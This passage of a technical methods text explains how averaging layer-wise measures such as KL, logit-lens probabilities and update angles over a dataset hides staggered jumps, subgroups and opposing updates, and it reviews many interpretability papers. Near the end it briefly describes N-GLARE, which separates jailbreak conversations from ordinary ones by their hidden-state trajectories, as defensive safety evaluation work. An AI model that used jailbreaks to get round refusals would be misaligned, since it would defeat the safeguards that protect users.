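KL(p̄ ‖ q̄) ≤ (1/N) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

KL measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart from samples. Pooling the examples discards which example each sample came from, and losing that information can't make the distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL between the pooled distributions is at most the average of the per-example KLs. When every example starts from the same distribution, as here, the two values are equal only if all the examples also end at the same distribution.

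Two papers can therefore both report an "average KL" for the same layer and model and differ by a factor of 15. A methods section needs to state whether averaging comes before or after computing the KL. The gap between the two values is also informative, at least when all the examples share a set of answers, as in multiple-choice questions. It is much less informative for unrelated texts. If the next word should be "Paris" in one text and "seven" in another, the averaged distribution doesn't match the model's prediction for either text.

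### Jumps at different layers

Averaging also hides how individual examples change from layer to layer. Suppose the probability of the final answer in each of ten examples stays at 0.05 until a single layer raises it to 0.95, and this jump happens at a different one of ten successive layers for each example. The average then rises by 0.09 per layer, from 0.05 to 0.95. After five of these layers, the average is 0.5, with five examples at 0.05 and five at 0.95. The probability jumps at a single layer in every example, but an analyst who sees only the average would conclude that the model gradually becomes more confident.

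Ten examples that each rise by 0.09 per layer give the same average as ten that each jump at a different layer. The standard deviation across examples distinguishes the two cases. At the halfway point, it is 0.45 if the examples jump and zero if they rise together.

The order of averaging also distinguishes examples that jump at different layers from examples that rise together. If the answer and everything else count as two outcomes, each jump has a KL of 2.65 nats. A tenth of the examples jump at each of the ten transitions, so the mean KL at each transition is 0.265 nats. The KL between successive points of the averaged curve is only 0.016 to 0.059 nats. For examples that rise together, the two calculations agree.

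Psychologists have known about this problem since the first half of the twentieth century. Smith and Ell (2015) write in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* that William Estes warned early on that a mean learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Estes published his paper on the subject in 1956. *Revisiting Hebb* makes the same point about memory experiments, where gradual improvement in data pooled over participants does not guarantee that anyone learned gradually.

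Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each jump from about 50% accuracy to near-perfect accuracy at a random point in 100 blocks of trials. The group average rose smoothly. When they aligned the learners by the block in which each began a long run above 83% accuracy and averaged again, the sudden jump reappeared. Real participants in a rule-learning task also showed a sudden jump, with accuracy rising from 56% to 97%, almost entirely between two successive blocks.

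The statisticians Kneip and Gasser recommended aligning curves before averaging them, because when curves are shifted relative to one another, structure in the average gets smeared or may disappear. For layer-wise data, the natural point of alignment is the commitment layer, the layer after which an example's top prediction no longer changes.

Alignment can also create a jump. By definition, the top prediction just before the commitment layer is a different token, so the aligned average will rise somewhat there even if every example changed slowly. Smith and Ell had the equivalent problem because their criterion rules out high scores just before it is met and low scores just after. To measure the distortion, they simulated 676 kinds of learner with known accuracy, and they found almost none at their participants' accuracy levels. An analyst who aligns layers needs a similar control that uses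 synthetic trajectories of known shape.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found staggered jumps in neural networks' loss curves over training. They split the loss in two ways, by example and by direction of movement in the model's parameters. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, clustering the loss curves of individual examples recovered the positions of the digits. It did not reveal when the model learned to carry a digit, because each example's loss was itself a sum over several skills. The curves for separate directions revealed both.

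How much this matters for layer profiles depends on how widely real examples differ in the layer at which they settle. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied models that predict class labels from tables of data and found that many predictions settled in the early layers while others kept changing through the middle or late ones. The proportions varied strongly between datasets. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six open language models and found that tokens settle late in most of them, although the settling layer varies between tokens and between models. If most tokens settle within a few late layers, averaging spreads out the jump less than in the ten-example case above, but it still hides the tokens that settle early.

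### Rare large steps

A mean does not show how evenly the examples contribute to it. A mean KL of 0.1 nats over 100 examples can come from 100 equal steps of 0.1, or from 5 steps of 2.0 and 95 of zero. The first case has a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of zero, while the second has a median of zero and a standard deviation of 0.44. If the layer acts on only five examples, it is useful to ask what those five have in common, but the layer profile doesn't show that so few are affected.

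Small samples make this worse. A random sample of 20 from the 100 examples will miss all five large steps about 32% of the time, and the layer will then seem to do nothing. JSD limits the problem somewhat because it cannot exceed 0.693, so a mean JSD of 0.1 requires at least 15 of the 100 examples to have a nonzero JSD.

Sometimes the individual values show that the mean is a fair description. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each token's hidden states at neighbouring layers of Pythia-410m, a small open language model. They plotted one curve per token with the dataset mean on top, then clustered the curves as vectors and found two groups. For about 99.6% of tokens, the hidden states turned by similar small angles in the middle layers, around 0.45 radians. The hidden states of the other 0.4% hardly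 turned there, and the tokens the researchers checked in this group were the first in their documents.

If the small group does not turn at all, it lowers the mean from 0.45 to 0.448. Liu and colleagues were studying how the average loss depends on depth, so they could reasonably concentrate on the majority. Because their check uses only angles, it rules out a sizeable hidden group of inactive tokens but does not test coherence.

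### Subgroups and their proportions

The examples in a dataset often fall into known groups, and a mean over all of them depends on how many are in each group. *NerVE* (2026), a method for studying how the feed-forward parts of a model spread variance over dimensions, pools all token positions because its estimates need large samples. Pooling hides differences that appear in the paper's own breakdown by position, where the estimated effective number of dimensions differed by up to 125% between early and late tokens in some models.

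*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* measured how many coordinates of the hidden state each token needs and found two separate groups. Frequent tokens needed about 8 and rare ones more than 128. If a dataset held equal numbers of each and the rare tokens needed exactly 128, the mean would be 68, which fits neither group. Adding technical text would raise the mean even if the model treated every token as before.

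Changing proportions can reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose an analyst compares the average commitment layer for correct and incorrect answers in two datasets of 1,000 questions.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 900, at layer 24 on average | 100, at layer 26 |
| Hard dataset | 300, at layer 18 on average | 700, at layer 20 |
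| Both pooled | 1,200, at layer 22.5 | 800, at layer 20.75 |

Incorrect answers commit two layers later than correct ones within each dataset, but 1.75 layers earlier when the datasets are pooled. The order reverses because most of the incorrect answers come from the hard dataset, where all answers commit early. Weighting the two datasets equally restores the two-layer difference, with averages of layer 21 for correct answers and layer 23 for incorrect ones.

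### A study of certain and uncertain answers

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) asked whether a language model processes an answer differently when it is uncertain. They gave multiple-choice questions from 11 collections to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and used the tuned lens to read the probabilities of the answer letters after each layer. They counted incorrect answers as uncertain and correct ones as certain, a rough proxy that misclassifies confident mistakes and lucky guesses.

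For each question, Kim and colleagues followed the probability, from layer to layer, of the letter that ranked first at the final layer. They then averaged these curves over all questions from all the collections, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In every model, the two averages rose sharply at about the same layers, although the curve for incorrect answers stayed lower afterwards. Kim and colleagues concluded that models commit to an answer abruptly and at certain layers, largely regardless of uncertainty.

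When questions jump at different layers, their average rises more smoothly than the individual curves, so staggered jumps can't have produced the sharp rise in the averaged curves here. A probability can rise by at most 1, so if the mean rises by 0.3 in one layer, the probability must have risen there for at least 30% of the questions. The finding that many questions jump at the same layers, whether answered rightly or wrongly, is therefore fairly secure.

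The finding that uncertainty makes little difference is less secure, because the lower curve could include questions on which confidence jumps later. For example, if confidence on four-option questions starts at 0.25, one layer might raise it to 0.95 for 80% of the correct answers but only 60% of the incorrect ones. The averages would jump together, to 0.81 and 0.67, even though the share of questions still undecided would be twice as large among the incorrect answers. The averages would be the same if confidence jumped on every question at that layer but ended lower for the incorrect answers. Late jumps can't explain a gap that lasts to the final layer, though, because by then the model has settled on an answer to every question.

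Kim and colleagues went beyond averages by computing each question's commitment layer (which they call prediction depth) and plotting the distribution. It peaked at similar layers for correct and incorrect answers. This is the right check for staggered jumps, but the plot again pools all the collections, which differ in difficulty and size. For Llama-3-8B, for example, one science collection contributed 11,679 questions and another 2,556. Incorrect answers come disproportionately from the harder collections, so the pooled comparison mixes the effect of being wrong with the effect of the collection, as in the table above.

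The paper's correlations within each collection avoid this. Some collections are split into versions, which makes 17 sets of questions. With five models, that gives 85 correlations between being wrong and committing later. According to the paper, 97% of them are positive and 80% are below 0.300, but a count from its published table gives 81 positive (95%) and 58 below 0.300 (68%).

A correlation of 0.3 is not negligible here, although Kim and colleagues call these correlations weak. When half the answers are wrong, it means that models commit to incorrect answers 0.6 standard deviations later on average. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, this difference was significantly larger on collections where the model was more accurate, which the averaged curves could not have shown.

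*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) points towards the same difference in models that describe images. It tracked how much probability each layer gives to the tokens that end up ranked highest. In three model families, this probability rose earlier for truthful words than for hallucinated ones, and the gap was clearest at roughly layers 20–30. The comparison is indirect because these models generate free text and the measure covers dozens of candidate tokens rather than one answer. The curves are also averages, so the gap could mean either that more of the truthful words had settled by those layers or that all of them were slightly further along.

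The evidence from Kim and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than their averaged curves suggest. Much of the decision happens at the same layers whether the answer is right or wrong, but within almost every set of questions the wrong answers tend to settle somewhat later. It is also unclear how far the shared jump extends beyond this format, because every question required a single-letter answer. The jump may partly mark the layers where a model converts a choice it has already made into a letter. Repeating the analysis with free-form answers would test that.

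## Measuring the direction of layer updates across a dataset

The simplest way to include direction in a layer profile is to replace the KL or the cosine with a signed metric. Averaging the update vectors themselves preserves more information about direction. Both methods can show which way a layer pushes the prediction, but opposite updates from different examples cancel in the average.

### A signed number per layer

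If the analyst knows which token matters, such as the correct answer, they can measure how much each layer changes its log-probability. The change is positive if the layer makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. For example, if a layer changes the logits for Paris, London and Rome from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0), the log-probability of Paris rises by 0.238. Over all layers, these changes sum to the token's final log-probability minus its initial one.

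An alternative is the margin, which is the token's logit minus the logit of another chosen token. In the same example, the margin of Paris over London rises from 1 to 2.

The log-probability of Paris and its logit margin over London are insensitive to different changes. If Paris, London and Rome start with equal logits, a layer that lowers either London's or Rome's logit by 1 raises the log-probability of Paris by 0.237. The margin distinguishes these cases because it rises by 1 only when the layer lowers London's logit. But the margin also stays the same if a layer raises the logits of Paris and London equally and lowers Rome's. When Paris is already nearly certain, its log-probability hardly changes. Increasing its lead over both rivals from 5 logits to 10 raises its log-probability by only 0.013.

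Many answers take more than one token, so *TRACE* averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens at each layer. An answer with tokens at −1.0 and −0.2, for example, scores −0.6. Scoring every candidate answer this way gives a short vector per layer and requires one forward pass per candidate.

The cosine between a layer's output and the residual stream it is added to is another signed measure, and it needs no readout. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts computed it for each layer of Llama 3.1 70B and averaged over ten school mathematics problems. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing features already in the stream, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as writing something new. The cosine is near zero at the first layer, at first mostly positive after that, and then negative for most of the remaining layers in the first half.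 Around the middle, it turns sharply positive. At about the same depth, the layers' outputs become shorter relative to the stream, and the logit lens's predictions begin to converge on the model's final prediction.

The usual cosine between a layer's input and output would hide that switch. If the stream is (10, 0), the updates (−1, 3) and (+1, 3) give input-output cosines of 0.95 and 0.96, but update-stream cosines of −0.32 and +0.32.

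The cosine's sign still leaves out most of what the layer did. The updates (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) have the same cosine, although their new components point in opposite directions. Each adds three times as much in a new direction as it removes from the old one, but the negative cosine suggests only erasure. Csordás and colleagues point out this limit, and they also warn that models may store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions, so shrinking the stream as a whole need not erase any particular feature.

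A signed number can also track a property of the text instead of a token. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad learned a direction at each layer that separates harmful prompts from benign ones, then projected the last token's hidden state onto it. The projection rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts and stays flat or oscillates for benign ones. The measure is reproducible, since directions learned from different random splits of the data have cosines above 0.97. However, the residual stream usually lengthens with depth, so the projection would rise even if the state stayed at a constant angle to the harm direction. A repeat of the analysis should also divide each projection by the length of the state to remove this effect.

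### Layer contributions that sum to a probability

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, splits a token's final probability into signed contributions from the layers. For a target token, let f(h) be the probability that the logit lens assigns to it when decoding the hidden vector h. Nguyen chooses a set of layers and starts from a baseline, the average hidden vector over the positions in the sequence. The method then integrates the gradient of f along a straight line from each chosen state to the next. The integral of a gradient along a path equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends, so the contribution of the j-th chosen layer is

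cⱼ = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

and the contributions sum exactly to the final probability minus the baseline's.

This result makes the integration unnecessary, and the default version of the method computes no gradients. Apart from the first term, which starts at the baseline, the contributions are differences between neighbouring points on an ordinary logit-lens curve, so anyone with the curve can get them by subtraction. Nguyen acknowledges that the identity is elementary.

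The table gives the contributions for four tokens of the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", produced by the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its tokenizer splits Hanoi into "H" and "anoi". The layer 16 column is the total minus the other four.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
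| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

"Capital" loses 0.081 at layer 14 and regains it at layer 15. The signs show this small reversal, but a KL profile would not, because its values at both layers would be positive.

The first column is for layer 12, the first layer chosen, so its 0.959 for "capital" covers the first three-quarters of the model. Choosing more closely spaced layers would divide this value up.

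Like KL, probabilities make early growth hard to see. When three layers raise a token's probability from 0.1% to 2.0% in equal logit steps, they add only 0.002, 0.005 and 0.012, although each layer raises the log-probability by almost exactly 1. The log-probability is therefore better for finding where an answer starts to rise.

Nguyen acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that a layer gets credit only for what the final readout can decode immediately. If an early layer retrieves a fact and a later one turns it into a token, the later layer gets all the credit. The method is meant to find a prediction's onset, the earliest layer by which the running total reaches a set fraction of the final change and stays there. Nguyen proposes to check the onset by disabling layers, and expects that disabling the onset layer will lower the token's probability most. Until someone runs that test, the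 onset describes only when the prediction becomes readable.

### Averaging the update vectors

A signed number needs a token or a direction chosen in advance. An analyst who has neither, or who wants to follow several candidates together, can work with the whole update vector:

1. Decode the logits at every layer, at a position with the same role in every example, such as the last token of the prompt.
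2. Subtract from each logit vector its own mean.
3. If the task has labels, keep only the logits of the label tokens, and subtract the mean of those.
4. Subtract each layer's vector from the next layer's. The result is dᵢₖ, the update of example i at transition k.
5. Average the updates over the examples to get the mean update mₖ, and compute their coherence Cₖ from the unit-length updates.
6. For each transition, report the mean length of the individual updates, the coherence, and the angular rotation from one transition to the next.

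Angular rotation is the angle between two successive update vectors a and b:

θ(a, b) = arccos[ a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ]

An angle of 0° means that the second layer's update points in the same direction as the first's, and 180° means that it points in the opposite direction. At 90°, neither update has a component in the direction of the other. When the vocabulary is large, unrelated updates tend to be close to 90° apart, so an angle near 90° needs to be compared with the angle expected by chance.

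Step 3 can change the results a lot, because vector length counts every token equally, however improbable. Suppose a layer raises the answer's logit by 5 and moves 50,000 irrelevant tokens by 0.1 each, half of them up and half down. The irrelevant tokens contribute 500 to the squared length and the answer contributes 25, less than 5% of the total. Restricting the vector to the labels avoids this. For free text, which has no labels, one can instead weight each token by its probability, which also brings the measure closer to KL.

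Restricting the vector also discards information. If a layer raises the logits of A, B, C and D by 3 each, the second centring reduces that update to zero. The layer may have done something important, such as preparing the model to answer with a letter, so the labels' average rise relative to the full vocabulary is worth plotting as a separate curve. With only two labels, a centred update has one dimension, so its rotation can only be 0° or 180°.

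Here is the procedure for two examples and two layers, with logits for Paris, London and Rome.

| | Start | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, raw | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Example A, centred | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Example B, raw and centred | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |

Both examples end with Paris at a probability of 0.909. In A, the first layer raises Paris relative to London and the second raises it relative to Rome. In B, the order is reversed. Every update has a length of 1.414, and the mean update across the two examples is (1, −0.5, −0.5) at both layers, with a coherence of 0.866. The KL is 0.309 at the first layer and 0.267 at the second in both examples, so even separate KL curves would not distinguish them.

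Centring the logits changes the angles between updates. A's two updates are 72° apart in raw logits and 60° apart after centring. The 12° difference comes from a shift that doesn't change any probability.

### Rotation of the mean and mean rotation

In the example above, each update turns by 60° between the two layers, so the mean of the individual rotations is 60°. The mean update doesn't turn at all, because A and B turn in opposite directions and averaging the vectors first cancels the turns.

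Conversely, the mean update can change direction even when no individual example's update does. Suppose one example has the updates (3, −3, 0) and then (1, −1, 0), while another has (0, 1, −1) and then (0, 3, −3). Neither example's update changes direction, so the mean rotation is 0°. But the first example has the larger update at the first layer and the second example has the larger one at the next, so the mean update turns by 82°. Scaling each update to length 1 before averaging removes this effect.

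At low coherence, the rotation of the mean can be almost meaningless. Suppose 51 of 100 examples have the update (+1, −1, 0) and the other 49 have its opposite. If two of the 51 updates reverse at the next layer, the mean update also reverses, a rotation of 180°. The mean individual rotation is only 3.6°, because the other 98 updates keep the same direction. The coherence is 0.02 at both layers, so low that an analyst should not interpret the direction of the mean. If the examples divide exactly in half, the mean update is zero and its rotation is undefined.

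Mean individual rotation can hide differences between examples. An average of 90° can come from examples that all turn at right angles, or from a dataset in which half keep their direction and half reverse. A histogram of the angles at each transition distinguishes these cases.

In their version of this analysis, Logit-Trajectory, Jung and Jung describe the pattern across a whole dataset with signals such as coherence and angular rotation. They work at this level because explanations of single sentences can miss how a model behaves across data, especially for criteria such as safety that no single rule defines. They report consistent patterns across 6 languages and 5 language-processing tasks. In their case study on safety classification, they report how well the trajectories separate visually and how well they classify.

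The formulas in this section are general. "Rotation" can refer to either of two quantities, which differ in the order of averaging and may be 60° or more apart. Anyone comparing results with those of Logit-Trajectory therefore needs to check that both use the same order of averaging as well as the same term.

The patterns are consistent across so many languages and tasks that they are less likely to be accidents of one dataset. They could still come from the readout rather than the model's processing, because a readout that misrepresents early layers may do so in much the same way for every language. Repeating the analysis with a second readout would help to distinguish these two explanations.

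### When opposite updates cancel

Coherence can be zero across a dataset even when a layer raises the right answer in every example. Suppose the right answer is Paris in a third of the questions, London in a third and Rome in a third. The layer's updates are (2, −1, −1) for Paris, (−1, 2, −1) for London and (−1, −1, 2) for Rome, and their mean is zero. If instead half the answers are Paris, a quarter London and a quarter Rome, the coherence is 0.25 and the mean update favours Paris. In both datasets, the coherence depends entirely on how often each answer occurs.

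People who write multiple-choice tests usually try to spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. On such a test, a working model should produce low coherence in letter logits.

One remedy is to reorder each vector by role, with the correct answer first. Every update in the example then becomes (2, −1, −1), and the coherence is 1. Putting the model's final answer first works the same way, but the updates will then tend to favour the first entry by construction, because the final answer is whichever token ranks highest after them.

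Another remedy is to keep a separate mean for each answer. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions that share 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all questions to which the model gave the same answer. Each group has the same members at every layer, so subtracting its average at one layer from its average at the next gives the group's mean update in the residual stream.

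The average states for different answers separate abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of held-out questions whose state is closest to the average for the model's own answer jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and the other three models also show a one-layer jump. Chance is 6–8%. An overall mean would not show this separation, because the group averages are moving away from each other.

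Rana reports the spread alongside the means, measured as the average squared distance of the group averages from their common centre, divided by the average squared distance of the questions from their own group's average. This ratio rises 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. It also helps check the jump because it uses the states as they are, while the nearest-average test rescales them to keep a few large dimensions from dominating the distances.

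Averages grouped by the model's answer identify that answer in 86–94% of test questions at 90% of the network's depth. Averages grouped by the true answer identify the true answer in only 61–75%, as expected, since the models get between a third and half of the questions wrong.

Rana also tested whether the models use these averages. For questions that the model answered wrongly, Rana added to the model's state the difference between the right answer's average and the given answer's. At 90% of depth, this corrected 83–97% of wrong answers, compared with 2–4% for random moves of the same length. Moves this late are nearly half as long as the state, and Rana notes that they could write the answer in directly. The timing is better evidence, because the moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers at every depth tested before the jump.

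Even good group means don't capture all of each update, and the size of the remainder should be plotted separately across layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), a study of image models, subtracts the average path of each class and measures the share of each update that is specific to the individual image. That share peaks at a different layer from the size of the updates, the change in distances between images, and the gain in evidence for the class. A layer can therefore add class evidence while moving the features only modestly.

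Without labels, the analyst has to look for groups in the updates. One quick check is to run principal component analysis on the unit-length updates without subtracting their mean. If half the examples have the update (+1, −1, 0) and half have its opposite, the coherence is zero but a single axis accounts for all the squared length. If the updates point evenly in every direction of the plane, the coherence is also zero, but the leading axis accounts for only half. The three balanced answers above also give one half, so this check can't distinguish them from evenly spread updates, and the analyst still needs to cluster the updates.

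### Separating the predictable part of an update

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, removes a shared part from each update without using labels. For each token, Yoo finds others with similar hidden states and fits a simple map T that predicts the next layer's state from the current one. The map sees one token at a time, so it can't use the surrounding text directly. The transition then splits into

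hₖ₊₁ = T(hₖ) + r

where r is the part that the map fails to predict. Yoo calls r the residual, which has nothing to do with the residual stream.

In seven small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, the full update points almost exactly the same way as the predicted update T(hₖ) − hₖ, while the remainder r often points more than 60° away from it. Because the full update is the sum of the predicted update and r, this near-perfect alignment mainly shows that r is short. For example, if r is a tenth as long as the predicted update and at right angles to it, the cosine between the full and predicted updates is 0.995.

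Yoo also claims that r matters disproportionately for the output. Yoo replaced the layer's true output with T(hₖ), ran the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Tokens with larger prediction errors tended to have larger KL divergences. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models, 0.87 and 0.61 in two Mamba-type models, which use no attention, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

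But replacing the true state with T(hₖ) subtracts r from it, and subtracting a longer vector will usually change the output more, whatever its direction. To show that r has special importance, the experiment would need a control that subtracts random vectors of the same lengths. The correlation also depends on how well the map fits. In one comparison, it was 0.80 where the linear maps had low errors and 0.06 where they had high errors.

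Yoo's main measure of alignment is the absolute value of the cosine, which gives an exact reversal the same score as perfect agreement. The paper also uses the signed cosine as an auxiliary measure, and this is the appropriate one for questions about direction.

### One coordinate per text

Contributions from different examples cancel in an average because they are added in the same coordinates. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each text its own coordinate. It describes a model by its log-likelihood vector, whose entries are the log-probabilities the model assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. It uses the logit lens to treat the network up to each layer as a separate model, so a language model becomes a path through a 10,000-dimensional space.

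Before comparing two vectors, they subtract each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. For the centred vectors qᵢ and qⱼ and N texts,

2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N

The text averages cancel in the difference between two models, leaving the difference in log-likelihood on each text minus its mean over the texts. The formula therefore estimates KL as half the variance of this difference across texts. It has the same form as the small-update formula for a single prediction, with texts in place of tokens.

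If the log-likelihoods of four texts change by (+2, +2, −2, −2) across a layer, the mean change is zero, but the variance is 4, so the estimated KL is 2. The vector of changes also shows which texts gained. If all four texts gain 2 instead, centring removes the change and the estimated distance is zero. The method therefore detects subgroups that change in opposite directions well but misses an improvement common to every text, so an analyst should plot the mean log-likelihood next to the distances.

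Kishino and colleagues express the distances in bits per byte of text. In Llama 3 8B, the distance is 4.0 between layers 1 and 2, 22 between layers 16 and 17, and 1.7 between layers 31 and 32. In Llama 2 7B, the distances between the same layers are 0.61, 1.6 and 1.3. Models of the same type have similar profiles, and their paths jump where the distances peak.

The value of 22 bits per byte is safer to read as a distance between log-likelihood vectors than as an estimate of KL. The median distance between randomly paired models in the same study is 2.1, so this one layer would appear to change the predictions ten times as much as swapping in an unrelated model. At about four bytes per token, 22 bits per byte is about 60 nats per token, far above the half a nat at which the small-update formula began to fail in GPT-2 Small. Kishino and colleagues also note that the logit lens is noisy at shallow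 layers and suggest using the tuned lens instead.

Each coordinate depends only on the probability the model assigns to the text as written. If a layer moves probability from one wrong continuation to another, the vector stays the same. The mean update in logits has a separate value for each token, but it averages over the examples, which the vector keeps separate.

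## Following each example through the layers

An analyst who keeps one trajectory per example can look at the dataset before choosing how to summarise it. The trajectories form a table with a row for each example and a column for each layer, and averaging each column still gives the layer profile. If each cell holds a single number, the table omits direction. Storing whole states or update vectors instead preserves both direction and the differences between examples until the analyst summarises them.

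The storage needed depends mostly on what is saved for each example at each layer. For 2,000 examples in the largest GPT-2, with one token position each and two bytes per number, one probability per layer takes 0.2 megabytes, the residual-stream states take 307 megabytes, and the full logit vectors take 9.6 gigabytes. Storing the states is usually enough, because the readout can turn them into logits later.

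The choice of summary can decide whether an analysis finds anything. *Probe Trajectories Reveal Reasoning Dynamics* (2026) follows a trained classifier along the text that a reasoning model writes, so its trajectories run over tokens instead of layers. Average pooling gave near-random results, while max pooling reached an AUROC of up to 95%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

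### Aligning on the commitment layer

Let cᵢ be the commitment layer of example i, after which its top prediction no longer changes. To align the examples, count layers from cᵢ and average at each relative position r:

P̄(r) = (1/Nᵣ) Σ pᵢ(cᵢ + r)

The sum runs over the Nᵣ examples that have a layer at that position.

The ten staggered jumps that averaged to a ramp earlier could occur in a 24-layer model, with one example jumping at each of layers 11 to 20.

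| Layer | Mean probability | Layers from commitment | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.23 | −2 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.41 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 18 | 0.77 | +1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | +2 | 0.95 |

The left half rises by 0.09 per layer. In the right half, the whole rise of 0.90 happens in one layer, as it does in every example. The KL also matches its value in the individual examples, at 2.65 nats for the transition into the commitment layer and zero elsewhere, instead of 0.265 nats at each of ten transitions.

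Alignment discards the absolute depth of the jump, so a histogram of commitment layers should accompany the curve. In this model, the aligned curve includes all ten examples only from 10 layers before commitment to 4 layers after. Outside that range, the average covers fewer examples, and the curve can move simply because some have dropped out.

The jump that alignment creates by definition can appear even in pure noise. Suppose the readout at every layer is a coin toss between two answers that scores +1 if it matches the final answer and −1 otherwise. The ordinary average is 0 until the last layer, where it is 1 by definition. The aligned average is 0 up to two layers before commitment, −1 one layer before, and +1 from commitment onwards, so it jumps by 2 even though the model made no progress.

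Readers can recognise this case because the aligned curve dips just before it jumps and the commitment layers are concentrated at the end of the network, with half the examples committing at the last layer and a quarter at the one before. Another safeguard is to align on the top prediction but plot a different quantity, such as the length of the residual-stream update, because the definition of the commitment layer does not force that quantity to jump.

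### Clustering the curves

Alignment works best when all the examples follow the same curve at different depths, but their curves may differ in shape. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes one such shape in language models: a dip towards the wrong answer between 25% and 90% of depth, followed by a late correction. In an average, a rise in other examples can cancel this dip.

Clustering can separate such groups without labels:

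1. Write each example's values as one vector, with an entry per layer.
2. Decide whether to align the curves first, and whether to rescale them.
3. Run a method such as k-means, which finds a chosen number of mean curves and assigns each example to the nearest.
4. Plot each cluster's mean, its size and the spread around it.
5. Repeat on random halves of the data to see whether the same groups return.

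The method returns clusters even when the data have none. Two staggered examples that jump n layers apart have curves 0.9√n apart, so k-means with two clusters separates the examples that jump at layers 11–15 from those that jump at layers 16–20. The jump times are evenly spaced, so this split doesn't reflect two real groups, even though it removes 52% of the squared distance to the mean curve. Each cluster's mean is still a ramp, only steeper than the overall mean, rising by 0.18 per layer.

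After alignment, the ten curves coincide, so clustering cannot separate them. Clustering therefore tends to find differences in timing if done before alignment and differences in shape if done after. Groups are more convincing if they also differ in something the clustering did not use, such as the topic of the question.

The same procedure can cluster whole update vectors, preferably with each vector's entries reordered so that the correct answer comes first. Otherwise the clusters may just reflect which answer is correct.

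### Comparing distributions layer by layer

When examples fall into two known groups, such as correct and incorrect answers, an analyst can compare the groups' full distributions of a measure at each layer instead of their means. Halfway through the ramp, ten examples that jump at different layers have the same mean as ten that rise together, but the two groups' histograms do not overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them is at its maximum of 0.693.

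Small samples inflate this number. With B bins and n examples in each group, two samples from the same distribution give a JSD of roughly (B − 1) / (4n), or 0.045 for ten bins and 50 examples per group. Shuffling the group labels and repeating the calculation gives a baseline for the actual data.

Separate histograms for each layer also don't show how individual examples change between layers. If half the examples stay at 0.05 and half stay at 0.95, the histograms are the same as if every example switched to the other value at each layer. The analyst needs to read each example's row in the table to tell these cases apart.

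Comparisons between correct and incorrect answers also need care, because the questions differ along with the answers. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) trained linear predictors of whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. The predictors were much less accurate at ranking several attempts at the same question than at ranking attempts at different questions, so they had partly been detecting how hard each question was.

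*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured the distances between final-layer states at different steps of written reasoning. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and diverged in the late steps. A single distance for the whole path would dilute this late difference.

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses distributions to rate a model's safety without having it write any answers. It follows paths over the turns of a conversation or growing prefixes of one prompt, not over layers. It averages the layers within each of three groups (lower, middle and upper) and follows each group separately.

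From ordinary conversations, they find a benign subspace, the few directions in which the states vary most. For each state hₜ on a path, let r(hₜ) be the part of its deviation from the benign mean that lies outside this subspace. Their turning angle is

θₜ = arccos[ (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) · r(hₜ) / (‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ ‖r(hₜ)‖) ]

An angle below 90° means the path moves further from the benign subspace, and an angle above 90° means it moves back towards it. Any step within the subspace gives exactly 90°. This angle is different from angular rotation, which compares two successive updates.

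Lin and colleagues divide each path into slices by how far along its length they fall. In each slice, they compute the JSD between the angle distributions for two kinds of conversation, such as ordinary ones and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals). They sum the values over the slices and average over the three layer groups.

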